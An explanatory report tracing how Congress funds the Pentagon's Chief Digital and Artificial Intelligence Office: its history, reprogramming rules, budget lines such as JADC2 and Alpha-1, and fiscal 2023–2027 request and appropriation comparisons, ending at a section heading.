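# How House Defense Appropriators Fund the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

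## The office, the subcommittee and how the money is granted

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the US Department of Defense's central organization for data, analytics and artificial intelligence. It writes policy on how the armed forces adopt these technologies and runs some widely used systems, including the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control and intelligence platform that Palantir built. "CDAO" also refers to the officer who leads the office. Congress funds the office through the defense appropriations act, which it writes for each fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense drafts the House version.

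The department renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change followed a September executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that existing programs and solicitations continue, that the order does not change current AI regulations, and that the office's website now lists only two of its officials. The House committee finished its fiscal 2027 bill in June 2026, before the order, so the old name is the one to search for in the budget record.

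### Four organizations become one

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, created the post of CDAO in a memo of December 8, 2021, effective February 1, 2022. The memo covered three existing bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and the Chief Data Officer. Her follow-up memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), added the office behind Advana, a data platform.

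The Defense Department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 under its chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and ran larger efforts in areas such as predictive maintenance and disaster relief. The CDAO succeeded the center and took over its acquisition authority, the power to run its own purchasing.

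The Defense Digital Service supplied software specialists for urgent problems. It also brought a right to ask for waivers from department regulations that got in the way of digital projects.

The CDAO gained the Chief Data Officer's authority to access all of the department's data. A 2019 law complicated this part of the merger because it required that officer to report through the chief information officer. Hicks could align the post with the new office "operationally" but could not change the reporting line, so she asked for draft legislation to do so. By November 2024, the office's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), listed Chief Data Officer among the CDAO's titles.

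The Pentagon comptroller's staff began Advana (short for "advancing analytics") in 2019 to combine incompatible databases for a financial audit. Officials kept finding other uses for it, until the system struggled to handle the load. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth split it in January 2026 into a financial management system, a "War Data Platform" and a set of application services. The name will probably change in later budget documents.

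Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reported that the data office, the digital service and the AI center stopped operating as independent entities once the CDAO reached full operating capability in 2022. Some accounts differ on which organizations merged. MeriTalk, a trade news site, also includes the Maven program, but neither of Hicks's memos mentions it. The history on the CDAO website puts the number of organizations at four.

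### The move under the research chief

For its first three and a half years, the office reported to the deputy secretary, who manages the department day to day. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. He also asked Michael to deliver a department-wide AI strategy within 60 days, propose changes to the CDAO's charter within three months, and deliver a plan for Advana and the Maven Smart System within 120 days.

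Feinberg argued that one official should oversee AI from research to use in the field, and that the big shared platforms needed a clear long-term owner. The CDAO (2025) announced that the move would speed up AI adoption across the department. A defense official promised that it would not add "additional review layers or bureaucratic processes".

Several people who had run these programs disagreed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that taking an office away from the deputy secretary signals to the force that "This isn't a priority" (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025). He also worried about the CDAO's working ties with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. One former official quoted in the article said the move could be good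 if it meant AI had become an ordinary part of how the department works, but thought a research office was an odd place for something that needed to be deployed widely and quickly.

Plumb and Horowitz (2025), a former head of the office and a former Pentagon policy official, made the fullest version of the objection. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, they argued that the department's difficulty was getting working tools into general use, and that a research office would treat those tools as experiments. Their main example was a command-and-control program that the CDAO led. Technologists, commanders and senior Pentagon leaders worked on it together, and it reached a minimum working version in eighteen months and deployed globally six months later. They expected that, under the research chief, such projects would have to pass through the department's slow administrative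 and budget process.

Later events don't clearly support either side. In January 2026 Hegseth kept the CDAO under Michael but put it in charge of seven priority AI projects. One of these, the chatbot service GenAI.mil, had passed a million users by the office's own count, so it was well beyond a laboratory experiment. Hegseth also ordered any part of the department that refuses the CDAO data to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. That order gives the office more leverage, but it also confirms that disputes now go to the under secretary before they reach the deputy secretary. Congress funded the office through the same yearly bill before and after the move, so any new budget delay would arise inside the Pentagon, where officials prepare the request.

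Congress could decide for itself whom the office reports to. The Congressional Research Service, which calls the 2025 move "an effective demotion", cites the Defense Innovation Unit as a precedent. Congress required by law that the director of that unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, report directly to the secretary.

### Two committees, two kinds of bill

A law of that sort would normally come from the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. They write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy, creates or reshapes programs and authorizes spending on them, but does not supply the money. The bills' titles reflect this division. The House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill, *H.R. 8800*, opens "To authorize appropriations", while the House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2026 spending bill, *H.R. 4016* (2025), opens "Making appropriations".

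If the authorization act approves $100 million for a program and the appropriations act provides $80 million, the program has $80 million to spend. Miller (2026), in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 Defense Appropriations Act*, notes that the numbers in the two bills rarely align. A news story that takes its CDAO figure from the authorization bill therefore doesn't show how much the office can spend.

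The House Armed Services Committee still gives the CDAO work. One item in its *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, a package of amendments to the fiscal 2027 authorization bill, directs the office to brief the committee on how the department buys commercial weather data, but provides no money. In June 2026, Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed adding the CDAO to the 2018 statute behind the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also without funding.

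The subcommittee's members question Pentagon officials, review the budget request and draft both the spending bill and the accompanying committee report, which contains the funding tables, the reasons for changes and the instructions to agencies. For fiscal 2026, they held six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions between February and June 2025. The CDAO's charter requires it to coordinate any communication with the appropriations committees through the Pentagon comptroller.

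### One fiscal year, from request to spending

Fiscal 2026 is a good example, partly because most of the process ran late. The President must by law send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) records that the fiscal 2026 request came out in stages between May 2 and June 26, 2025.

Without waiting for the rest, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) had a draft bill ready for the subcommittee's meeting on June 10. The full committee approved the bill on June 12 by 36 votes to 27, and the House passed it on July 18 by 221 to 209. The sums in the committee's version are called the "House mark". The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own bill on July 31, but the full Senate never acted on it.

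The fiscal year began on October 1 without an appropriations law. The department went 42 days without new appropriations, then ran until January 30 on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that held it broadly to the previous year's funding and barred new research programs. Meanwhile, House and Senate negotiators wrote a final bill and a joint explanatory statement, which sets out the agreed sums line by line. After a second funding gap of four days, the President signed the bill on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

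The table tracks the two kinds of money that matter most to the CDAO through those steps. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, are in billions of dollars, and cover the whole department.

| Step | Date | Research and development | Operation and maintenance | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | May–June 2025 | 142.0 | 295.7 | 831.2 |
| House mark | June 2025 | 147.7 | 283.3 | 832.0 |
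| Senate committee | July 2025 | 140.5 | 302.8 | 852.5 |
| Final law | February 2026 | 145.9 | 294.4 | 839.2 |

The House proposed more for research than the President requested and about $12 billion less for operations. The Senate committee went in the opposite direction on both, and the final law set amounts between the two. A House mark is therefore an opening position, and a cut to an office proposed in June may be gone by the following winter.

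Once the law takes effect, the White House budget office releases the money in portions and the department begins to obligate it, which means committing it through contracts, salaries and orders. The Pentagon's later budget books list an "actual" figure for the year, which can differ from the enacted figure because the department may move money after Congress grants it.

### Two accounts under different rules

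How freely it can do so depends on the account, and the CDAO draws on two. Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide (RDT&E, Defense-Wide) pays for developing and testing technology, such as new AI tools, outside the military services. Operation and Maintenance, Defense-Wide (O&M, Defense-Wide) pays for civilian staff, support contracts and running costs.

Congress controls the research money more tightly than the operation and maintenance money because of how the committee report defines "program, project, and activity", the unit to which a 1985 deficit-control law applies. For research, the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025) defines it as the most specific item in the act, the committee reports and the Pentagon's list of research lines, known as the R-1. In practice, that is a single numbered budget line, or program element.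 For operation and maintenance, the committee made an exception and defined it as the entire appropriations account.

Congress treats the line containing a CDAO research project as a separate unit, while the office's operating money is a small part of a unit that also pays for many other defense agencies.

### Moving money after the law passes

Reprogramming means shifting appropriated money from one purpose to another within an account. The department can make small shifts on its own, but it needs prior approval from the congressional defense committees for shifts above a set limit.

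The department can move up to $15 million or 20 percent of a research line, whichever is less, in or out of that line without asking. The 20 percent limit applies to lines below $75 million. The department can therefore move $8 million on a $40 million line, but only $15 million, or 5 percent, on a $300 million line. The limit is cumulative, so the department cannot get around it by splitting a $20 million shift into four parts of $5 million.

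Operating money has no 20 percent test, but even with the account-wide definition, the department faces limits on moving it. In O&M, Defense-Wide, the department needs prior approval to shift more than $15 million between sub-activity groups, the smaller headings inside the account. This rule does not cover shifts within a single group. For most of the military services' operating accounts, the general rule applies only to shifts between budget activities, which are much broader headings, though the committee also lists particular groups it wants to protect.

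Items that Congress has deliberately changed have a separate protection. If the funding tables raise or cut an item, or the report provides money "only for" some purpose, that item becomes a congressional special interest item. The department must list it at the stated amount on the Base for Reprogramming (DD Form 1414), the baseline for measuring later shifts. In the operating accounts, the committee bars the department from using below-threshold shifts to undo such a change. If Congress cuts $5 million from an item there, the Pentagon cannot use such a shift to restore the money, even though $5 million is well under the usual limit.

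The form is due within 60 days of the law's enactment, and the department may not reprogram any funds until the committees have it. Afterwards, the comptroller must send the committees a standard funding report (DD Form 1416) every quarter for research lines but only once a year for operating accounts. The House committee narrowed that gap by asking for quarterly data on operating accounts too, down to the sub-activity group.

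The final law kept the House's main terms. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, the joint explanatory statement for that year, repeats the definition, the $15 million threshold and the 20 percent test. It also cites a provision of the act that required the department to submit its reprogramming requests by June 30, 2026.

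## Finding the office's money in the budget books

The CDAO's money is spread across several lines of the federal budget. Its research funding comes through six program elements, only three of which have the office's name in their titles. Its operating funding has no line of its own in the main budget tables. To get a yearly total, a reader has to find these amounts and add them up.

The Pentagon publishes those pieces in two kinds of book. The summary books, the R-1 for research lines and the less detailed O-1 for operating accounts, give sums with almost no explanation. The justification books, which run to many volumes, explain what each line would buy and who manages it. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War in its budget documents, posts all of these books on its comptroller's website, which has a page for each fiscal year back to 1998.

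### Six research lines

The fiscal 2027 edition of the research table, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), came out in April 2026. Each row has a line number, a program element number, a title, a code for the stage of work, and the amounts in thousands of dollars. Line numbers change between editions, so it is better to search by program element number. Searching by the office's name misses most of its money. "Chief Digital" appears in three lines that total $11.2 million of the 2027 request, but not in the office's three other lines, which total more than $3.5 billion.

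| Line | Program element | Purpose | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO Dem/Val (demonstration and validation) | 0604123D8Z | Data and AI strategy, removing barriers to adoption, shared digital tools | By 2024 | Still open in 2027 |
| CDAO Activities | 0606135D8Z | Management support for the office's data and AI work | By 2024 | 2025 |
| CDAO MIP (Military Intelligence Program) | 0604124D8Z | Prototypes for military intelligence | By 2025 | 2025 |
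| Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) | 0604122D8Z | Shared data and command software for joint forces | 2025 | Still open in 2027 |
| Alpha-1 | 0604133D8Z | Common, reusable AI tools and prototypes | By 2025 | Still open in 2027 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | 0608140D8Z | Data, analytics and AI tools for the whole department | 2026 | Still open in 2027 |

"By 2024" means that the line had a request or spending in that year and may be older.

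JADC2, Alpha-1 and Enterprise Platforms need to be checked before they are added to a total, because the office's name isn't in their titles. Readers can check them in exhibit R-2, the narrative for each program element in the Office of the Secretary's research justification book. HigherGov, a company that sells data on government contracts, publishes summaries of these narratives. Its *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, which covers the 2025 request, describes the CDAO as leading that line. HigherGov's *Enterprise Platform and Capabilities Software Pilot Program* describes the office as having primary responsibility for carrying out the platforms line.

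The evidence that Alpha-1 belongs to the CDAO is weaker. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists the Office of the Secretary of Defense as its manager, but that is true of all six lines, so it doesn't show whether the CDAO runs this one. Cooper (2024), in *CDAO's Alpha-1 Portfolio Advances Pentagon's AI Technology Development*, described Alpha-1 as the CDAO's own portfolio and cited the head of one of the office's task forces. That is enough to include it, though doing so affects the totals more than one might expect.

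A few neighboring lines are easy to add to the CDAO's total by mistake. The Joint Staff's "Office of the Chief Data Officer", which has a $67.0 million request for 2027, is a different organization. The Joint Fires Network also has separate funding, although it received data software from the CDAO's command-and-control program.

### Adding the lines together

The table gives the April 2026 figures in millions of dollars. The totals come from the unrounded sums, so the figures in a column can add up to 0.1 more or less than the total shown.

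| Line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2026 reconciliation | 2027 request | 2027 reconciliation request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO Dem/Val | 330.3 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 11.2 | – |
| CDAO Activities | 8.9 | – | – | – | – |
| CDAO MIP | 10.3 | – | – | – | – |
| JADC2 | 413.2 | 293.6 | 275.0 | 2,109.9 | – |
| Alpha-1 | 48.5 | 395.9 | 250.0 | 969.8 | 500.0 |
| Enterprise Platforms | – | 387.2 | – | 481.8 | – |
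| **Total** | **811.3** | **1,085.8** | **530.0** | **3,572.7** | **500.0** |

For 2025, the R-1 lists JADC2 in two rows with the same program element number, with $141.6 million under system development and $271.6 million under management support. Only the management support row continues into 2026 and 2027, and a reader who counts only that row will miss about a third of JADC2's 2025 money.

The reconciliation columns show what the budget books call mandatory funding, which is money from outside the yearly defense bill. For 2026, it comes from Public Law 119-21, the reconciliation law of July 2025. For 2027, it is only a request. The Department of War (2026) asked for $350.0 billion of its $1,450.0 billion total as mandatory funding, and the extra $500 million for Alpha-1 depends on Congress providing it in a separate law.

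The 2027 request is about 3.3 times the 2026 amount if reconciliation money is left out of both years, and about 2.5 times if it is included in both ($4,072.7 million against $1,615.8 million). Comparing the full 2027 request with only the regular 2026 money gives a ratio of 3.8, which overstates the increase because it counts reconciliation money in only one year.

### A 97 percent cut that mostly wasn't

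The CDAO's six budget lines together rise by $274.5 million, or 34 percent, from 2025 to 2026, even though the Dem/Val line falls by 97 percent, from $330.3 million to $9.1 million. Dem/Val alone is therefore a misleading measure of the office's funding.

Some of the missing money almost certainly moved to other lines. HigherGov describes Enterprise Platforms as a new program that consolidates earlier efforts under one budget activity to make software easier to manage and deliver. The Pentagon also stopped requesting money under CDAO Activities. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* page lists a 2026 request of zero, so that small line began to disappear with the Pentagon's request, not with a cut in Congress.

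The summaries do not identify which old lines supplied the new one. Between 2025 and 2026, Dem/Val, CDAO Activities, CDAO MIP and JADC2 fell by a combined $460.1 million, while Alpha-1 and Enterprise Platforms grew by a combined $734.6 million. Even if all the money cut from the first four lines went to the other two, the remaining $274.5 million must have come from somewhere else. It could be new money or a transfer from another account. Enterprise Platforms belongs to a pilot category in which one budget line can pay for developing, buying and maintaining software, so work that the operating account used to fund could have moved there too.

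The office's regular research funding grew in 2026 only if Alpha-1 is counted. The other lines fall from $762.7 million in 2025 to $689.9 million in 2026, a drop of almost 10 percent. Anyone quoting the larger total should say that it includes Alpha-1.

In 2027, by contrast, all four surviving lines rise, so none of them is being cut to fund another. JADC2 accounts for $1,816.3 million of the $2,486.9 million increase in regular funding, or 73 percent. Alpha-1 accounts for 23 percent and Enterprise Platforms for nearly 4 percent. The office's own budget is growing, although the department might be shifting some of the cost from other organizations that already pay for similar software.

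JADC2's growth also appears to be a change from the Pentagon's earlier plans. When the department requested $222.9 million for the line in fiscal 2025, it forecast $199.9 million for 2027, according to HigherGov. The actual 2027 request is more than ten times that forecast.

### Taking the series back to 2023

Each R-1 gives final figures for the year two years before the fiscal year in its title. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), the fiscal 2025 edition, therefore gives actuals for 2023, and the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), the fiscal 2026 edition, gives them for 2024. The 2024 column in the earlier book can't replace those actuals, because the Pentagon printed the book while a continuing resolution was in force and filled in the column at the resolution's funding level.

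In both books, the search should start with the lines named after the office. JADC2 had no money under its present number before 2025, and Enterprise Platforms did not exist until 2026, so a 2023 total built only from today's large lines would miss most or all of the office's research money.

The requests roughly show how the lines began to split. For 2024, the Pentagon asked for $615.2 million for Dem/Val, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* page, and $17.2 million for CDAO Activities, also according to HigherGov, for a total of $632.4 million. For 2025, HigherGov gives a Dem/Val request of $371.8 million, which is $243.4 million less. That drop is close enough to the year's new JADC2 request of $222.9 million to suggest that the Pentagon moved command-and-control work out of Dem/Val a year before the larger reshuffle, though the similar amounts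 alone can't prove it.

The CDAO has closed its technology directorate, which had an allotment of over $340 million in fiscal 2024. The closure does not necessarily explain the $321.2 million drop in Dem/Val between 2025 and 2026. A directorate is a group of staff and projects that can draw on several program elements, each of which is a legal limit on spending. Closing the directorate does not cancel the money that Congress provided, and its projects may continue under other managers. The $340 million should not be subtracted from the office's total or added to it.

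### What the 2027 request would buy

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) quotes budget documents that propose more than $2 billion in 2027 for a program called Mission Command Applications, compared with over $240 million planned for 2026 and over $103 million for 2025. Most of the proposed increase would expand access to Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that military headquarters already use, which would receive more than $1.5 billion of the 2027 money.

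The article gives no program element number, but the amount fits only one of the six lines. HigherGov lists Mission Command Applications as a project within JADC2 in the 2025 exhibit, and JADC2 is the only CDAO line with a 2027 request above $2 billion. The Maven licenses are therefore very probably funded under JADC2, program element 0604122D8Z. Final confirmation would come from the 2027 R-2 exhibit for that number.

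The program pays for licenses on several networks, engineers to connect new data sources and digitize paper or manual workflows, and the cloud computing to run it all. It also maintains a system that lets other companies build and release applications on Maven, and pays some of those companies to fill gaps in the command-and-control software. Users include the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau.

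Another $60 million would go to the Virtual Joint Operations Center, a command center that runs in a web browser. The CDAO plans to use it to supplement cloud-based systems such as Maven by giving troops with poor connections a current picture of operations.

Mission Command Applications leaves at most about $110 million for the rest of the JADC2 line. In the 2025 exhibit, that remainder included software that collects, converts and routes data between networks, and the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which commands test joint planning and digital connections.

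Officials explained the increase as Maven's move "from rapidly deployed product to program of record". A program of record has an established place in the department's long-term budget, and Deputy Secretary Feinberg gave Maven that status on March 9, 2026. The Pentagon plans to continue the spending after 2027, requesting more than $1.9 billion a year for Mission Command Applications from 2028 through 2031.

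The 2027 request for Maven access alone is larger than the current ceiling on the department's Maven contract with Palantir. The department signed the five-year agreement in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. If most of the requested money went to Palantir, the department would need a higher ceiling or another contract.

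Much of the money in a larger CDAO budget of this kind would pass through the office to pay for software that other parts of the military use, so the office itself wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion. If those organizations now buy some of their own licenses, part of the increase could replace spending elsewhere in the Pentagon. The budget documents' description of a shift from "fragmented deployments" to a shared system is consistent with that possibility, but the R-1 has no matching reductions marked as transfers to JADC2.

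The money outside JADC2 would pay for work closer to the office's original job of building tools that the whole department can share. Alpha-1 would get $969.8 million in regular funding, plus the $500 million of reconciliation money, for reusable AI tools and prototypes that work across combat, readiness and business systems. Enterprise Platforms would get $481.8 million for tools to find, analyze and act on data.

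### The missing operating figure

The office's money is harder to find in the operating account. The Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026) has no CDAO line for 2025, 2026 or 2027. As the Senate Appropriations Committee noted in its explanatory statement for 2026, the O-1 does not break funding down below the sub-activity group, and a single office can be smaller than that.

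The CDAO's operating money is probably in line 480, "Office of the Secretary of Defense". This table shows that line alongside the office's research totals, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year and type of money | Six CDAO research lines | Whole Office of the Secretary operating line |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 actual | 811.3 | 2,869.8 |
| 2026 enacted | 1,085.8 | 2,128.9 |
| 2026 reconciliation | 530.0 | 1,016.2 |
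| 2027 request | 3,572.7 | 3,832.8 |
| 2027 reconciliation request | 500.0 | 1,067.5 |

The two columns should not be added. Line 480 pays for many policy and management offices, so it can change for reasons unrelated to the CDAO. The line's regular funding fell by about $741 million in 2026, and the 2027 request would raise it by $1.7 billion. Neither change is evidence of what happened to the CDAO's staff or support contracts.

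The next place to look is the Office of the Secretary's operating justification, a separate volume from the research justification in each year's Defense-Wide budget documents. If a year's volume has no separate amount for the CDAO, the correct entry for that year is "not published separately", not zero. Estimating the amount as a fixed share of line 480 would be guesswork.

The missing operating figure may also explain the $139.9 million often given as the office's fiscal 2025 budget. That number matches none of the 2025 actuals in the research lines. The closest is $141.6 million, for the smaller JADC2 entry, which covers only part of one program. The $139.9 million can't be the whole budget. If it is operating money, it leaves out all $811.3 million of research spending, and if it is part of the research money, it still leaves out more than $670 million. Anyone citing the number should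 therefore name the account it came from.

### AI procurement outside the total

Procurement is a third kind of money, used to buy finished equipment, and the 2027 request includes very large sums of it for AI. The CDAO's total depends on whether a $4.2 billion procurement request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" belongs to the office.

The closest match in the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) is a $29.5 billion request for an "AI Arsenal", all of it reconciliation money. It would pay for secure data centers at several sites and the AI chips and supercomputers to fill them. The regular request for all programs in the same procurement line is only $213.0 million, so a $4.2 billion AI item in that line would have to come out of the $29.5 billion.

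The book lists the AI Arsenal under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has overseen the CDAO since August 2025, so the office plausibly has some role in it. But the under secretary oversees other organizations too, and neither the book's executive summary nor its breakdown of the line mentions the CDAO or "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". Including the $4.2 billion would double the office's apparent 2027 request, so it should not count toward the office's total unless a more detailed exhibit assigns it there.

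## Comparing the request, the House proposal and the final law

The appropriations committees show their changes to each request in funding tables headed "Explanation of Project Level Adjustments". A row normally gives the sum the President requested and the sum the committee recommends, with each increase or cut listed underneath beside a brief reason. The tables are not part of the bill, but Section 8006 of the fiscal 2026 bill, as the House Appropriations Committee describes it, requires the Pentagon to carry them out as if they were in the act's text.

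The tables identify a research line by its R-1 line number and title but omit the program element number. The line number can change from year to year; CDAO Dem/Val was line 130 in fiscal 2024 and line 141 in fiscal 2026. A reader can find a program in the committee's table by looking up its program element in that year's R-1 to get the line number.

| Fiscal year | House report | Final law | What complicates the comparison |
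|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 117-388 | Public Law 117-328, December 2022 | Law almost three months late |
| 2024 | 118-121 | Public Law 118-47, March 2024 | Law almost six months late |
| 2025 | 118-557 | Public Law 119-4, March 2025 | Full-year continuing resolution, with no table of lines |
| 2026 | 119-162 | Public Law 119-75, February 2026 | House tables omit the request; reconciliation money comes on top |
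| 2027 | 119-715 | None yet | Part of the request depends on a separate law |

Fiscal 2023 is the most ordinary of the five years. House Report 117-388 lists the request and the House mark, and the joint explanatory statement gives the final amounts. The office opened in February 2022, shortly before the Pentagon submitted that request, so some of its money may still be listed under the names of the organizations it absorbed.

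### The House adds money in fiscal 2024

For fiscal 2024, the House Appropriations Committee (2023) proposed more for the office than the President requested. These are the figures in its draft report, in millions of dollars.

| Line | Request | House committee | Change | Printed reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO Dem/Val | 615.2 | 704.5 | +89.3 | Program increases (59.9), transfers from other lines (29.4) |
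| CDAO Activities | 17.2 | 13.4 | −3.8 | Excess growth |
| CDAO MIP | 34.4 | 34.4 | 0 | – |
| **Total** | **666.8** | **752.3** | **+85.5** | |

The draft predates the full committee's amendments. The official version is the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), dated June 27. The amendments probably changed little for the office, because a member describing the bill on the House floor that September put the CDAO's share at $751 million (Congressional Record, 2023). Judging by that figure, the member seems to have counted all three research lines.

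The 13 percent increase reflected less support for military AI than its size suggests. The largest addition, $50.0 million, was for a "management innovation pilot" and other activities. The pilot's main product was to be a secure website where Congress could follow projects at a different organization, the Defense Innovation Unit. Two smaller program increases, including one for simulation, totaled $9.9 million.

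The remaining $29.4 million came from thirteen other places in the defense budget, in amounts from $213,000 to $5 million. Most of these transfers were labeled "enterprise digital alignment". The committee wanted the CDAO to build shared tools to replace the separate ones that other offices were developing, so this part of the increase would have given the office more work as well as more money.

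### What the printed reasons mean

The reasons are stock phrases that recur across hundreds of lines. The examples below come from the 2024 House draft, the 2026 joint explanatory statement and the Pentagon's baseline form, *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026).

| Printed reason | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess growth, unjustified growth | The request rises faster than the budget documents can justify | Army operating forces, 2026: −$659.0 million |
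| Insufficient information | The Pentagon did not explain well enough what the money would buy | Alpha-1, 2026: −$61.0 million |
| Prior year underexecution | The program was slow to use money it already had | Mission Engineering and Integration, 2026: −$22.0 million |
| Execution risk | The committee doubts that the program can use the full sum in time | Trusted and Assured Microelectronics, 2024: −$75.5 million |
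| Transfer | The committee moves the work and its money to another line | Thirteen transfers to CDAO Dem/Val, 2024 |
| Program increase | Congress adds money for a purpose it names | AI-ready data in Alpha-1, 2026: +$5.7 million |

Appropriators can give any of these reasons for cutting a program whose technology works. "Unjustified growth" means they thought the requested increase was too large, and a program cut for that reason can still end up with more than it had the year before. "Insufficient information" means they thought the budget documents didn't explain the request well enough, which the Pentagon can fix with a better justification book the next year.

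The short reason may also be incomplete. The $22.0 million cut to Mission Engineering and Integration, a neighboring research line, equals the reconciliation money that line received for 2026. That could be a coincidence, or the negotiators may have been taking back regular money that the reconciliation law had replaced.

The appropriators occasionally explain a cut at length. For 2026, they took $400 million from the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, in a cut labeled only "undistributed reduction". In the accompanying text, they wrote that the center gave unclear and inconsistent accounts of its regular and reconciliation money, and that the department supplied neither a test roadmap nor a workable project plan. When a CDAO line takes a large cut, the text after the table may contain a similar explanation.

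### Two years of late budgets

The House's fiscal 2024 proposal could not help the office for the first half of the fiscal year, because the government ran on continuing resolutions until the President signed the defense bill on March 23, 2024. Craig Martell, who led the office at the time, said the office had to "cannibalize" some efforts to keep others going.

His complaint follows from how a continuing resolution works. An office that plans to grow has last year's level of funding for this year's projects, so it can expand one only by slowing another. The delay can also hurt the office after the law passes, because it then has about six months of the fiscal year left to start work planned for twelve. If a program falls behind in its spending, the committees can later cut its funding for "prior year underexecution".

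In March 2025, Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of fiscal 2025 instead of a final line-by-line defense bill. The resolution set sums for whole accounts and did not adopt the committees' tables. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024) includes a House mark for each research line and a passage headed "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Activities". The marks show what the subcommittee wanted, but they had no legal force.

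For that year, it makes more sense to compare the request with what the Pentagon later reported. The department asked for $371.8 million for CDAO Dem/Val and recorded $330.3 million, or 11 percent less. It asked for $222.9 million for JADC2, the command-and-control line, and recorded $413.2 million across two rows of the R-1. If the request covered only the row that continues into later years, the comparable figure is that row's $271.6 million. Either way, JADC2 received more than the Pentagon had requested, in a year when Congress did not set its amount.

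### Fiscal 2026: a House bill without a request

The House committee approved its fiscal 2026 bill before the Pentagon had publicly released its full request, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Appropriators Want More Transparency for Big-Ticket Air Force Buys* noted. The committee therefore had to change the tables in its report (House Appropriations Committee, 2025), which have columns for "Fiscal Year 2025 Enacted" and "Committee Recommended" but none for the request.

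Comparing the House mark with 2025 funding can easily mislead, because the office was rearranging its budget. The Pentagon itself cut its request for CDAO Dem/Val to $9.2 million, from the $330.3 million it recorded for 2025. A House mark that matched the request would look like a committee cut of more than $300 million. Enterprise Platforms, a new line in 2026, would look like money the committee had added.

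The "enacted" column also needs care, because the full-year resolution had no table listing 2025 amounts for individual budget lines. Readers should check the short section on "Fiscal Year 2025 Enacted Positions" in the committee's report before using the column's figures.

The joint explanatory statement again includes the usual comparison. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees agreed on the sums in the "final table" column below. The last two columns come from the Pentagon's April 2026 R-1, and all figures are in millions of dollars.

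| Line | Request | Final table | Change and printed reason | R-1 enacted | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO Dem/Val | 9.2 | 9.2 | None | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Alpha-1 | 441.8 | 401.6 | −61.0 insufficient information; +15.0 autonomy enterprise platform; +5.7 AI-ready data | 395.9 | 250.0 |
| JADC2 | 297.8 | 297.8 | None | 293.6 | 275.0 |
| Enterprise Platforms | 402.8 | 392.8 | −10.0 insufficient information | 387.2 | – |
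| **Total** | **1,151.6** | **1,101.3** | **−50.3** | **1,085.8** | **530.0** |

Congress gave the office 4 percent less than the request, and most of the cut came from Alpha-1. Congress removed $61.0 million from Alpha-1 and added $20.7 million, for a net reduction of $40.3 million. The added money cannot replace what was removed, because Congress restricts program increases to the purposes printed in the table. That leaves $380.9 million for the work the department had proposed under Alpha-1, almost 14 percent less than it requested for that work.

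The joint table does not show which chamber wanted the cut. Finding out requires comparing the House report with the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), Senate Report 119-52. If only one of them has a similar reduction with the same reason, the idea probably came from that chamber.

The R-1's enacted figures are another $15.5 million lower than the joint table's. Each line falls by about 1.4 percent, which suggests that the Pentagon spread a general reduction across the account. The baseline form shows such reductions in the Army's main operating account, where separate provisions of the act, including one for "savings from efficiencies", cut $713.9 million on top of the $943.9 million cut in the funding table. The form lists the request, each change and the resulting sum together, so it is the best place to check how much money a line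 had after the law passed.

### The extra $530 million

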